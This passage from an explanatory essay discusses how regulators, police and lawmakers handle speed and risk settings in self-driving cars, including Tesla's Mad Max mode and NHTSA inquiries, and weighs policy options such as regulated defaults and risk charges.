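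NHTSA's response to Mad Max has been milder so far. In October 2025 the agency asked Tesla for information about the mode. It said that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Shepardson, 2025). Tesla also warns drivers that they are always responsible for the car's speed.

That month NHTSA also opened a formal investigation into traffic violations by the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes an alleged defect involving red lights, wrong-way driving, and improper use of lanes and railway crossings, but doesn't mention speeding. The agency had 62 complaints and 14 incident reports from companies. It asked Tesla for 33 details about each incident, including the software version and the type of violation, but not the speed profile. It also requested vehicle logs. Unless those record the profile, the agency won't be able to tell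 whether cars run more red lights in Hurry than in Chill.

Tesla's answer was due on 19 January 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that NHTSA extended the deadline twice, to 9 March. Later that month the agency widened a separate investigation into how the system performs in poor driving conditions. Marquette's *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (2026) reports that this investigation covers more than 3 million cars and followed nine incidents, in which one person died and two were hurt. No recall or formal finding about Mad Max appears to have followed the 2025 inquiry.

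Police have applied the ordinary rule that the driver is responsible. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* describes a traffic stop in Parker, Colorado, where officers caught a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver said the car was driving itself, and the police department replied that driver assistance "does not replace the driver".

### When nobody is driving

Holding the driver responsible makes sense when a person is supervising the car. Choosing a risk setting is then similar to choosing how hard to press the accelerator, and the person who chose it can see how fast the car is going and can brake. In a driverless car, the passenger may be asleep or under age, or there may be no passenger at all, and the owner may have chosen the setting months earlier.

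A petition that raises this problem alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones while the automated system is driving. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency received the petition on 23 September and opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 cars. The petitioner supplied three videos. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

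The claim is unproven, and Magid's drive past a school was in a supervised car, where responsibilities differ. But if the allegation is true, the agency can't attribute the speed to a human driver, because the company's software and settings would have caused it.

Some legislators have begun to move responsibility accordingly. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and the company behind the car will answer to the regulator. A 2018 British Act makes the insurer compensate victims first and lets it reclaim the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer can limit its cover if the owner altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks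 a traffic rule.

These laws don't make clear who is liable when an owner picks a faster setting from the maker's menu and the car then hits someone. It is probably fairest to hold the maker liable for every setting it offers, because it designed and tested them. The owner should be liable for tampering with the car or giving it false information, for example by falsely declaring a medical emergency to unlock a faster pace. Insurers can still charge owners more for a faster setting, since a premium reflects expected costs and need not imply blame.

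German law doesn't fully settle whether a car may favour its passengers. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines which moral dilemmas Germany's 2021 Act on self-driving cars leaves unregulated. The Act bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, but being a passenger doesn't seem to count as one. However, the national ethics commission stated in 2017 that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which seems to rule out a setting that favours passengers. The commission also warned against a state that prescribes the correct ethical choice for everyone, which gives some support to letting owners choose.

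An empty private car, such as one driving off to park, has no passenger to protect and usually nobody is in a hurry. So it should ignore the owner's faster settings and use the most cautious one that doesn't obstruct traffic.

### Four possible policies

A regulator could forbid owners from adjusting how their cars drive. Every car of a given model would then drive alike, which would make testing easier and remove the prisoner's dilemma. But a ban would also stop owners from choosing a gentler ride or a slower pace, even though those choices would harm hardly anyone. It might also put off some buyers, who would keep driving themselves.

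Letting owners adjust only comfort avoids most of these objections, provided that the comfort settings don't affect risk. But a setting that discourages hard braking can make a crash more likely, as in the earlier example from the Tartu reward function. The regulator would therefore have to check crash rates at each setting, even if the control is labeled only as smoothness.

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes a compromise between free choice and a mandatory setting. The state would require particular default settings, and users would keep limited control. The proposal draws on research into choice architecture, which studies how the presentation of options affects what people choose. People often leave a default unchanged, so a safe default protects others without forbidding every alternative.

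For ordinary driving, such a default should obey the speed limit and weigh everyone's safety equally. Tesla's Standard setting would not meet the speed limit requirement. The permitted range matters as much as the default, because the owners who change the setting are probably those who most want to go fast. Under the earlier 10% cap on added fatal risk, the fastest setting could be only 2.4% faster than the default and would still have to obey the speed limit.

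The remaining policy is to let owners choose but charge them for the added risk. Contissa and colleagues suggest higher premiums or more limited cover for egoist settings. For the 5% faster car in the example, a charge covering the full third-party risk would be $350 a year, or about 2.6 cents a mile. That would turn the owner's $120 gain into a loss, so most owners would keep the default, but someone with an unusually urgent trip could pay for that trip alone.

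Ordinary insurance would cost far less than this. If a policy pays at most $250,000 for a death, the faster setting adds only about $6 a year to the expected payouts to people outside the car. Limited cover would make the problem worse by leaving victims with less compensation. A proper charge would have to be based on the official value of preventing a death, and would probably be a tax. Even then, rich owners could buy the right to endanger others, and pedestrians near the car would be no safer if the money went elsewhere.

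For privately owned cars, a regulated default that owners can adjust within limits seems best. Owners could freely choose a more comfortable or slower ride. They could also choose to drive slightly faster if the car still met the crash limits and they paid a charge for the extra risk. They should not be able to reduce the weight the car gives to other people's safety. An owner travelling alone might reasonably increase that weight, as Millar's tunnel example suggests, but the car should go back to weighing everyone's safety equally when anyone else gets in.

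The car should also record which setting was active in every crash. Without that record, insurers can't price coverage for each setting and regulators can't tell which ones are dangerous.
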